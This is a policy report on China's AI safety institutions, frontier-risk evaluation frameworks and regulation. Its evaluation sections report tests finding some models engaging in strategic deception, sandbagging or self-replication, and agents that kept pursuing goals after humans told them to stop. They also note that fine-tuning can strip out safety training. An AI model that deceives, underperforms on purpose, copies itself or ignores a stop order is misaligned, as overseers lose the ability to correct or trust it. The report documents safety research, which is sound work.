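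The next proposal, on misuse, asks countries to work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups. The English version, but not the Chinese, also includes "the manipulation of public opinion". Governments can easily support cooperation against terrorist use, but cooperation against disinformation is harder because the Chinese state's idea of harmful information includes political criticism that other governments allow.

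The third proposal comes closest to the concerns of the early safety institutes. It calls for scientific consensus on risks and red lines, more investment in safety technology, and "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". This language is much more direct than the Third Plenum's call for a supervision system. The Chinese version of the initiative also mentions catastrophic and existential risks, so the founders did not add the terms only for foreign readers.

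But the Chinese text does not mention thresholds. It calls for early warning about such systems, which is weaker. A threshold is a level fixed in advance, such as a score on a test of help with making a pathogen, so people can later check whether a model has crossed it. A warning without a threshold depends on someone's judgement at the time. Both versions refer to red lines, which partly makes up for this, but they call for further agreement on where the lines are instead of drawing them.

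The remaining proposals are more conventional. One is for research institutions, companies and governments to share information on safety standards, regulation and technical research, and for standards organisations to work together. Another is for international research networks, joint scientific plans, exchanges of technical tools, and expert panels to identify and assess global risks. The last is for leading AI countries to help developing ones govern AI, through infrastructure, policy exchanges and shared platforms for safety testing.

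Singer and colleagues point out that the initiative describes safety institutes as working on evaluation, research and standards, much like the functions Britain gave its own institute. The founders clearly knew the British model, but they address almost everything to governments or the "international community". The six proposals set no tests or deadlines for CnAISDA and include no request that Chinese developers hand over a model. Either a sincere group of scientists without a budget or a foreign ministry might write such a text, so the initiative is better evidence of the founders' knowledge of catastrophic risk than of their ability to act on it.

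### Resources and legal status beside the British institute

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. In October, they repeated in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, and added that it still had no website in Chinese. An association that expected Chinese developers or officials to use its work would presumably have one.

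These figures are more than a year old, and CnAISDA could have hired people since. Its website was still online on 1 April 2026, when it was cited in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that works on extreme risks from AI. But in July 2026, a short news item from Xue's institute still described the association as a "collaborative network" of the same eight members and mentioned no secretariat, budget or staff. A short news item wouldn't usually include a budget, so the omission is only weak evidence that none exists.

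The comparison is also a little unfair to China. Britain put its money and testers into one new organisation, whereas China's testers work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI, which are members of CnAISDA. A proper comparison would count the people and computing power that those members devote to finding dangers in models. The figure of zero is right only for CnAISDA as a separate body, but it does mean that founding CnAISDA added no visible testing capacity to what its members already had.

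The British institute runs its own tests and studies how developers could make a structured case that a system is safe. CnAISDA has no tests to offer, so a foreign institute that wants to work on an evaluation has to work with a member, as Singapore did when it collaborated with BAAI on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Singer and colleagues still see some value in a clear point of contact. Before February 2025, a foreign official who wanted to discuss frontier risks with China had to guess which of several competing institutions to approach.

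The two bodies also differ in legal status. The British institute is part of the government. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, although some members sit under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model, so the difference in status matters mainly for accountability. Ministers have answered to Parliament for the British institute, and a politician can ask a named minister why it failed to test something. No Chinese ministry has publicly taken the same responsibility for CnAISDA.

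At WAIC in July 2025, an official publicly confirmed the government's backing for the first time, telling the audience that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the conference, identifies him as Huo Fupeng, director of a centre for innovation-driven development at the National Development and Reform Commission. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the commission might be the department behind CnAISDA.

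Huo's statement is evidence that CnAISDA is more than a private project of concerned professors, but he did not say whether "support" meant permission, a large grant or something in between. If the state had wanted CnAISDA to find dangers in Chinese models, the obvious support would have been money and access to those models. So far, the only support visible to outsiders is official approval and a good place on conference programmes. This is roughly what the positioning reading predicts, and what the mixed reading predicts for CnAISDA itself.

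### Work since the launch

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris came five months later, when it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC 2025. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened it. The speakers included Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about loss of control. The state broadcaster CGTN also advertised a live stream, *Live* (2025), of a public forum on "AI Development and Security" that CnAISDA hosted at the conference.

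One of the more important speeches came from a less famous speaker, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, who warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His institution tests models, advises on policy and helps write standards, so his warning may have more practical influence in China than one from Hinton. CnAISDA's panels also covered systemic risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and technical ways to verify international agreements. According to AI Frontiers, many people in the audience were probably hearing such ideas for the first time.

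Concordia AI calls this the first main forum or plenary at WAIC to focus explicitly on safety. The session made safety more prominent, but the number of forums on AI safety and governance across the conference hardly changed. Concordia AI counted 16 in 2025, up from 15 the year before. The session's most specific product was an updated set of voluntary company commitments, which CAICT had developed before CnAISDA existed.

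A year later CnAISDA held a smaller, more technical event. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a closed meeting at WAIC on 18 July 2026 about evaluation, standards and cooperation. More than 70 people took part, including members of conference delegations from the UK, the US, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

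Yao opened the meeting with his team's latest work on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that safety needs open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. Xue spoke on assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua on benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for grading safety capability. The participants then discussed how countries might recognise one another's standards and what role safety institutes should play.

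This agenda is more useful than that of the Paris launch, which covered farming and healthcare as well as loss of control. If Chinese and foreign testers used comparable methods, each side could check the other's claims about a model without having to trust them. But the organisers reported no agreement, joint test or published method. They gave the delegates' countries but not their names or employers, so the presence of British and American delegates does not show that either country's safety institute took part. Xue's institute also co-hosted the meeting, so it had good reason to describe it favourably.

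CnAISDA's leading figures do much of their relevant work under other names. In July 2025, two Tsinghua centres, one under Xue and one under Fu, helped host a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI, which also hosted, does not list CnAISDA as a host, although early warning is a central subject of the association's founding initiative. In the same week, Yao, Xue and Fu signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that called for red lines that outsiders could verify. In April 2026, Xue spoke about existential risk on Capitol Hill at an event convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, and the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) identified him there by his Tsinghua title.

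Within China, the best sign of influence also comes from individuals. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen chairs a standards working group, with Wei Kai as one of the vice-chairs, and that the group first met on 31 March 2026. The other vice-chairs come from bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At that meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways to recognise evaluation results across borders. A few days later, TC260, the national committee for information security standards, listed assessing AI "security capability maturity" among its priorities for the year, which is very close to the subject of Xu Jia's talk in July.

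Two of CnAISDA's experts, Zhou and Wei, now have a say in how China writes its standards, alongside people from the security services. This fits the expectation that the association would matter mainly through its members. It does not show that the association helped, because both already held senior posts at institutions that the government consults. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether CnAISDA added a lot to their influence or almost nothing.

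### WAICO as a possible replacement

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article on the September 2025 framework, predicted that the new Shanghai organisation, later named WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The reasoning was that China's internet regulator would keep control of domestic rules, while WAICO would represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN. If that is correct, CnAISDA was little more than a temporary measure.

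WAICO now exists, and it has far more political weight than CnAISDA has ever had. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China's foreign minister signed for his country, according to Kenyan public broadcaster KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and Xi praised the organisation at the conference the next day. The forecast seems to have been right about where China's leaders would put their diplomatic effort.

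It has failed so far as a prediction about CnAISDA. The closed meeting on evaluation took place two days after the signing, and the Institute for AI International Governance wrote afterwards that CnAISDA would continue "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes around the world. Two days is too short for one organisation to displace another, but China had been planning WAICO for a year, and the hosts would have had little reason to promise further exchanges if they expected to hand over the work.

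China also has a practical reason to keep both. WAICO belongs to 29 governments, so it cannot easily act as the Chinese counterpart of the British institute. The UK, the US and the Netherlands all had delegates at CnAISDA's meeting but are not members of WAICO. If China closed CnAISDA, it would lose a convenient way to talk to their experts and would save almost no money.

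## How Chinese institutions test advanced models for danger

The evidence that Chinese institutions are skilled at finding dangers in advanced models comes from CnAISDA's members and from Zeng Yi's separate institute in Beijing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the fullest results.

### From a feared harm to a decision

Evaluators start with a harm they want to prevent, for example an AI system that lets an unskilled criminal break into a company's computers. They work out what abilities the system would need to cause that harm and set a threshold for concern. Then they give the system tasks that resemble the harmful activity, usually on an isolated computer, and compare its results with the threshold and with what people could already do without it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold might then add safeguards, such as training it to refuse more requests, limiting who can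 use it, or holding it back.

Because the tasks only resemble the harm, a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers used it badly, or because it performed below its real level, which evaluators call "sandbagging".

Tests also differ in whether they measure what a model can do or what it is willing to do. A model that could explain how to make a dangerous chemical but refuses to would pass a test of willingness, at least until someone found a way around the refusal. Tests for content that the Chinese state forbids mostly measure willingness, because censors care about what a model will write. Chinese officials and experts are interested in both kinds of danger. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a September 2025 risk framework from China's most influential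 AI standards body that keeps the Communist Party's focus on "information content" but shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

### Red lines, yellow lines and three zones

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is mainly about the second kind of danger. Its thresholds are red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings based on concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

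These lines divide models into three zones. Developers can deploy a green-zone model routinely as long as they keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, developers should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk. The guiding principle, called the "AI-45° Law" after the diagonal on a graph, is that safety should advance at the same pace as capability.

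To assign a model to a zone, evaluators consider the deployment environment (where and under what controls people use the model), the threat source (who or what might cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model can do). The first two matter because the same skill is more dangerous in a criminal's hands than in a supervised laboratory. But testers can measure only the capability and have to imagine much of the rest, so the choice of zone is partly a matter of judgement. Even so, the framework is more specific than the Chinese text of CnAISDA's founding initiative, which left out thresholds.

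### What the July 2025 tests found

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 models. The report is dated 22 July, four days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI. The timing and the English text suggest the laboratory wanted foreign readers.

Eight of the 18 models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten came from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Thirteen of the 18 had published weights. The tests covered seven risk areas, which did not include politically sensitive content.

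| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving security puzzles, and attacking a system without human help | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, knowing hazardous facts, and refusing to share them | The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
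| Strategic deception and scheming | Making false statements under pressure, and underperforming on purpose | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developers' goals while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine without supervision | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
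| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to commit fraud | No zone |

The laboratory did not assign collusion to a zone because that risk depends on interactions among many systems and cannot be judged from a single model's ability.

Shanghai AI Lab's main conclusion was that no model had crossed a red line. But in biology and chemistry, it left open whether most models had passed an early-warning line, writing that it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment before it could claim more. It also found that newer models had gradually lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. That trend may be more useful than the zones, since a model can get steadily more dangerous for a long time without leaving the green zone.

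Yellow means controlled deployment, but most of the models had published weights, almost certainly including some of those rated yellow for persuasion. Anyone can download and run a model with published weights, so the developers of those models could no longer control how they were deployed.

### Cyber offence as a worked example

The laboratory considers two ways AI could make cyber-attacks worse. A model could help human attackers do more than they could alone, which evaluators call "uplift", or it could carry out an attack from beginning to end, which they call "autonomy".

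The laboratory imagined environments ranging from anonymous criminal servers to a large network of hijacked computers and a secret state operation. The threat sources range from attackers who want to reach more victims cheaply to governments running long campaigns against several targets at once. The testers measured capability with four existing sets of computer security questions, the largest containing nearly 48,000, and with general tests of coding, reasoning and other skills.

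To test whether models could break into a computer as well as whether they knew about security, the laboratory also ran "capture the flag" exercises, a common form of security competition. Each model got a virtual computer with standard security tools and an internet connection. It read a description of the target, then tried different actions and checked the results. It succeeded if it found a hidden piece of text, the "flag", that proved it had got in. The laboratory used forty professional-level tasks from CyBench, a benchmark built by other researchers. They simulate an attacker with some knowledge who uses a model to work faster and more accurately. A further experiment tested autonomy by requiring the model to analyse a weakness and then produce a working attack.

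No model crossed the yellow line in either experiment. On cyber risk, the framework therefore allowed developers to deploy all 18 routinely, with continued monitoring.

The laboratory also calculated a capability score for each model, which needs more careful reading than the zones. For each benchmark it used the formula:

*adjusted score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)*

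Each benchmark score is rescaled so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Half of the final score is the average over general benchmarks, and the other half is the average over benchmarks for the risk area, such as the security questions. On GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.3, while the lowest and highest scores were 4.9 and 61.2. Its adjusted score was (50.3 − 4.9) ÷ (61.2 − 4.9), or about 0.81. If the laboratory had included a stronger model that scored 90, the same DeepSeek model's adjusted score would have dropped to about 0.53. The score can therefore rank models tested together, but it cannot serve as a fixed threshold and should not be compared between reports.

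The Shanghai testers used Inspect, the British institute's open-source software, to test general "agentic" ability, in which a model uses tools over many steps. On GAIA, one of these tests, they allowed 75 messages per evaluation and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. They used another open-source program, OpenCompass, to test coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Shared software makes it easier for a British evaluator to understand and repeat a test, but the Shanghai and British testers could still disagree about the thresholds, which the software doesn't set.

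The laboratory ran most of the open-weight models on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and used the vendors' online services for DeepSeek's models and Meta's largest one. Eight A100s are enough to test finished models of moderate size, but are much less suitable for retraining the biggest ones to see what an attacker could get out of them.

### The February 2026 version

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's report with 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, now from six companies. They included two closed models, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao, but no DeepSeek model.

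For cyber offence, the new version has 32 test environments in four scenarios. In the capture-the-flag exercises, models that reasoned better generally attacked better. The models solved easy and moderately difficult tasks quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. The tests covered only models available by the end of January 2026, so newer ones may not share these limits. The researchers also had models attack and defend a system in repeated rounds, and found that this improved the repair of weaknesses.

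The work on deception is more worrying. Training data in which only 1 to 5 percent of examples were flawed could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects, and reducing the share of bad examples helped only a little. Liu and colleagues also studied agents that may pick up unsafe shortcuts as they save memories and build their own tools. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. An experiment with agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was more encouraging, because contact with other agents did not seem to make them less safe.

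Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. Training models to resist persuasion reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62 percent without harming their general abilities. This training helps protect models from manipulation by other models, but it can't be used on people.

The update is broader than the first report in several respects and adds tests of remedies. But it covers only five of the seven areas. It has no new tests for biological and chemical risks, which the laboratory had said it needed to assess more deeply. Its overview of the experiments also drops the column that placed results in zones. These omissions make the update less useful than the first report for judging whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

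### Beijing's broader benchmark

Zeng's institute, Beijing-AISI, takes a different approach with *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 94 kinds of risk in 20 groups. Seven groups cover basic safety, including privacy, crime, false information, hate, sexual content and the behaviour of agents. Eight cover use in specific fields, such as healthcare, finance and government. The remaining five deal with robots, science, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks.

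Only one of the benchmark's 20 groups is explicitly about catastrophe, but the science group includes biology and chemistry, and the agent tests cover whether a model accepts human interruption. The basic categories resemble the content rules of many Western companies. A category like "false information" could also suit a government that wants to control political speech, depending on which questions the testers include.

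The researchers tested 22 models and used five methods of attack to see whether the models' safeguards held. Nearly all did well on basic safety and on uses in particular industries, but they did much worse on agents, science, robots, social behaviour and existential risks. Some agents kept pursuing a goal after humans told them to stop. The researchers say the models did worse in these areas because developers have trained them for years against familiar harmful requests, often by teaching them to avoid certain words, but have done much less about harmful behaviour that looks harmless.

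Anthropic's Claude models ranked safest, and DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT models matched them or came close. Meta's Llama models looked robust in ordinary tests, but their rate of harmful answers rose at least several-fold under attack. A version of DeepSeek's V3.2 that the company had optimised for long reasoning was less safe than the standard version on several measures. Tong and colleagues publish this criticism and rank an American company's models above every Chinese one. This is some evidence of independence, particularly from DeepSeek, although ranking models is less politically risky than calling for one to be withdrawn.

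The benchmark mainly compares models. A developer can't tell from a low ranking when to stop, and a model that often gives harmful answers may still be too weak to help anyone do serious damage. The Shanghai framework, with its lines and zones, is better suited to deciding when to stop, but the Beijing tests cover a wider range of behaviour, so the two would be more useful together. The Beijing researchers cite the Shanghai report as valuable, but complain that existing evaluations in general cover emerging risks too little and rely too much on old datasets.

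### CAICT, BAAI and Tsinghua

There is much less evidence about CAICT and BAAI. Singer and colleagues write that these two and the Shanghai laboratory test models for risks ranging from outputs that might harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. They describe the three institutions together, so their account does not show how much of the catastrophic-risk testing CAICT or BAAI does. CAICT's head has warned about AI and weapons of mass destruction, which makes such testing there plausible but does not confirm it.

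In March 2025, the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts American trade and technology transfer with the organisations it names. AI Frontiers notes that the listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but that its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI and it will probably discourage cooperation. An American laboratory would at least want legal advice before checking BAAI's results.

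Andrew Yao's team at Tsinghua is trying to automate evaluation, which usually means having AI systems write test questions, play the attacker or grade answers. Automation could help testers keep up with the rapid release of new models, but errors by the grading system can affect thousands of results. The risks Yao has named concern catastrophe much more than forbidden content. The Institute for AI International Governance reported on his July 2026 presentation but gave no methods or scores, so his team's work is better evidence of the direction of Chinese research than of its quality.

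The same goes for the Safety Capability Maturity Model that Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented at that meeting. A maturity model is a scale for grading how well an organisation does something, typically from improvised practice at the bottom to measured and regularly improved practice at the top. Such a scale could show whether a developer has a proper testing process, but it would not replace the tests, since a company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model. The institute's account doesn't list the scale's levels or name a company that has used it.

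Concordia AI also monitors models over time, and launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it announced in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". That threshold may not be one of the framework's red lines, but the reported rise is consistent with the falling safety scores of 2025 and is another reason not to rely on the green results from that year.

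### How far the work has caught up

In October 2025, AI Frontiers called Chinese testing "far more nascent" than American and British work on evaluations, safeguards and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). It also noted that before the Shanghai report, China had engaged little with risks such as strategic deception and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

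That judgement now looks too harsh about the range of published work. Within ten months of it, the Shanghai laboratory had tested newer models and some remedies and had written a second version of its framework with Concordia, and Beijing-AISI had released its benchmark. None of this proves that China has caught up, because American and British testers have also made progress and nobody has compared the two sides on the same scale. The missing update on biological and chemical risks also suggests that some of the hardest work remains undone.

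Openness is one of the strengths of Chinese testing. The Shanghai reports describe the models, many of the tasks and the software in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them, and Beijing-AISI has put its benchmark on GitHub. These are advantages over an evaluation published only as a press release.

Outsiders do not seem to have repeated the main results of the 2025 Shanghai report. A publication list on a Tsinghua website, which credits the report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), says it was "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but doesn't name any. Even if the claim is true, adopting a framework is different from running the same tests on the same models and getting the same results. The later Chinese reports don't repeat the work either, because they use different models or different tests.

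### Testing before the weights are public

Limited access is the bigger weakness. The 2025 and 2026 Shanghai reports both covered models that were already available, and in 2025 the laboratory tested all the closed models through the developers' ordinary online services. The published Shanghai tests therefore came too late to affect a model's release, unlike some British and American tests.

Some Chinese experts want advanced models tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report that Zeng Yi led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, recommends such tests where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds fixed in advance. Contributors came from CAICT and from developers including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent, but the report does not represent their employers'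 positions. Its review of 24 countries found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. The report treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and catastrophic risks as something to assess in advance because their causes are still poorly understood.

Early testing is especially important for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the limits of the main framework in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The main framework's measures for yellow-zone models include checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model, all of which depend on control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

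They recommend setting lower thresholds for open models and testing the worst version that an attacker could make. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, so a test of the original model may greatly understate the danger. A green-zone model must remain acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards. Developers should release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired, though a user could still supply the missing information later.

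Tse and colleagues add society's resilience to the original three considerations. A country with good computer security can tolerate a more capable model than a country without it. This is reasonable for a model that stays in one country, but a published model is available in every country, so it is unclear whose resilience a developer in Beijing should use. They also leave loss of control out of the framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

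In August 2026, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the clearest sign so far of outside testing before a leading Chinese model's weights became public. The account, which comes partly from the company, does not identify the partners or what they found. It is therefore unclear whether the Chinese institutions that publish evaluations have begun to get this kind of access, which they most need, or whether only commercial security firms took part.

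## What binds Chinese developers to act on safety findings

Z.AI's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 is the clearest known case of a Chinese developer slowing a release because of a danger in the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the delay to the model's skill at hacking. The vulnerabilities the model found included some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and in widely used VMware and Apache software, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

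Z.AI appears to have delayed publication by choice, as no known Chinese rule limits the hacking ability of the models developers publish. The delay gave defenders a head start, but Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people changed the model once the weights were public.

Chinese rules dictate how companies disclose vulnerabilities, and they seem to restrict whom Z.AI tells about a flaw more tightly than whether it releases a tool for finding more. Z.AI had published a ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, all of which the company said were already known. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the ledger then disappeared from Z.AI's website, where the company now promises to publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

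### The leadership's calls for supervision

In July 2024, the party's Third Plenum mentioned the AI *anquan* supervision system in a single clause of a long decision. The clause does not specify which agency should run the system, which harms it should cover or when a supervisor could step in. According to AI Frontiers, many observers expected a Chinese safety institute that would test frontier models domestically. CnAISDA followed seven months after the decision, but it has no regulatory powers.

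The Politburo's study session in April 2025 was its first meeting devoted to AI development and safety since 2018, according to AI Safety in China. Its call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response outlines a working system, but leaves open who should monitor which models, what result should trigger a warning, and whether anyone may order a developer to stop.

Officials' most visible progress since then has been on emergency response. A guide from September 2025 sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity, but AI Safety in China notes that it does not explicitly cover frontier risks. New national measures from the same year require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but, Colville notes, not to the public. Both documents deal with incidents that have already happened, so a laboratory that discovers before release that its model could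 help someone make a pathogen would probably not have to report it.

Chinese leaders' language has moved closer to that of safety researchers. In his speech at WAIC in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控). DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, describes this as his first known use of the term for AI in particular; in January he had raised the idea about future technologies in general. The contributors were still unsure whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way foreign researchers do. In September, China's AI regulator also flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, according to AI Safety in China.

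Not all official advisers share this concern. In a November 2025 report, CAICT acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought such a loss of control unlikely in the near term (summarised in AI Safety in China). CAICT helps write standards, so its ranking could influence what "supervision" comes to mean in practice.

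### Binding rules and the harms they cover

Developers have the most reason to fear China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which are mainly about content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a safety standard for generative AI that tests for political content, and reports that ten of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 safety commitments had input into the standard. These ten companies therefore have practice in turning a government's definition of danger into tests that a model must pass.

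The measures barely address catastrophic risk. A model could refuse every forbidden political question and still give a competent chemist useful advice on a weapon. The measures also apply to services for the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, and it is much less clear that they cover a developer who only posts weights for download. However, they do give the state a way to check models, and regulators could add tests for help with biological weapons to an assessment that companies already know how to prepare for. That would be quicker than building a new system.

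Lawmakers have not yet done anything comparable. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law in late 2025 mentioned AI but created no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China. A single national AI law has also become less likely. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the expert drafts, argues that the approach is evolving rather than stalling, and that the government could add AI provisions to existing laws, such as the road traffic law, as it revises them (AI Safety in China). This would suit driverless cars better than general-purpose models, which have no dedicated law to amend.

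Some legal scholars want to go further. Concordia AI reports that a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed a model law on the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. It would require developers to monitor and assess their systems and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The model law would directly address the plenum's vague clause, but it is a proposal from academics. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive AI law, on the grounds that conditions were not yet right and that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

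Among the binding rules, a lesser-known set of ethics measures comes closest to a check on dangerous research. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued the measures on 2 April 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that exception.

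Such a committee could stop a project before a dangerous model existed, earlier than safety institutes usually get involved, but its members may be employees judging their own company's most valuable work. Institutions can also pay an outside service centre to do the review, but the same centre cannot do both reviews of one project. Much depends on the supporting standards, which CAICT and another standards institute plan to write. CAICT, a member of CnAISDA, is also considering a review centre of its own, which could give it a formal role in approving research even though CnAISDA itself has none.

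Chinese regulators can impose binding rules once they have decided which harm to address, as they did for human-like AI services such as companion chatbots. The internet regulator and four other agencies published draft rules in December 2025 and finalised them on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. Users under 14 need a parent's consent, and services must have separate modes for different age groups.

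The regulators also made the rules easier for industry by limiting them to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exempting everyday tools such as tutoring bots. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user was at high risk, for example of suicide. The final version instead requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. These rules cover serious harm to individuals, not catastrophic risk. But they suggest that a future rule on dangerous capabilities could appear within months, and that developers would probably persuade the government to drop its most expensive parts.

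### Controls on weights and exports

Beijing is considering measures to protect AI models as a national asset. They have little to do with safety, but they may give it the power to stop dangerous releases. Its talks with leading developers, which became public in July 2026, covered export licences and foreigners' access to the developers' models. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, adds that officials might make the theft or leak of model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

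*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a growing preference for a tiered system. Under this system, developers could freely release basic models, would need a security review for frontier ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive in China. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a version of this idea at a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court in May. In August, scholars and official media were still discussing it, and it had not entered legislation. By October, China had new AI export controls, which AI Safety in China described as "not the end of open weight".

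One of the scholars, Huang Li, makes a proposal clearly aimed at catastrophic risk. She wants the government to bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Under a strict reading of that rule, Z.AI could not have published GLM-5.3.

A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's best Chinese models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. This may be true of some harms, but the argument is weak for hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system wrote working attacks, sometimes for $50 or less per run. If an open model reaches similar ability at a similar cost, criminals will not need a data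 centre to use it for hacking.

Export controls would be an odd tool for safety. They would keep a dangerous model from foreigners but leave companies free to offer it in China, where, as Singer and colleagues have argued, a Chinese model is likely to cause trouble first.

### A governance framework without penalties

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official Chinese account of what can go wrong with AI. TC260, the national standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the internet regulator. Geopolitechs describes the first version, from September 2024, as a "toolbox" and not a hard law. That version already mentioned AI that helps people obtain knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons and, as an extreme scenario, AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control.

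Version 2.0, from September 2025, was more practical, with more than 30 measures for developers, operators and users, such as the ability to roll back to an earlier version of a model. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). China Daily reported that the new version also added a principle on preventing loss of control, with an addendum calling for ultimate human control.

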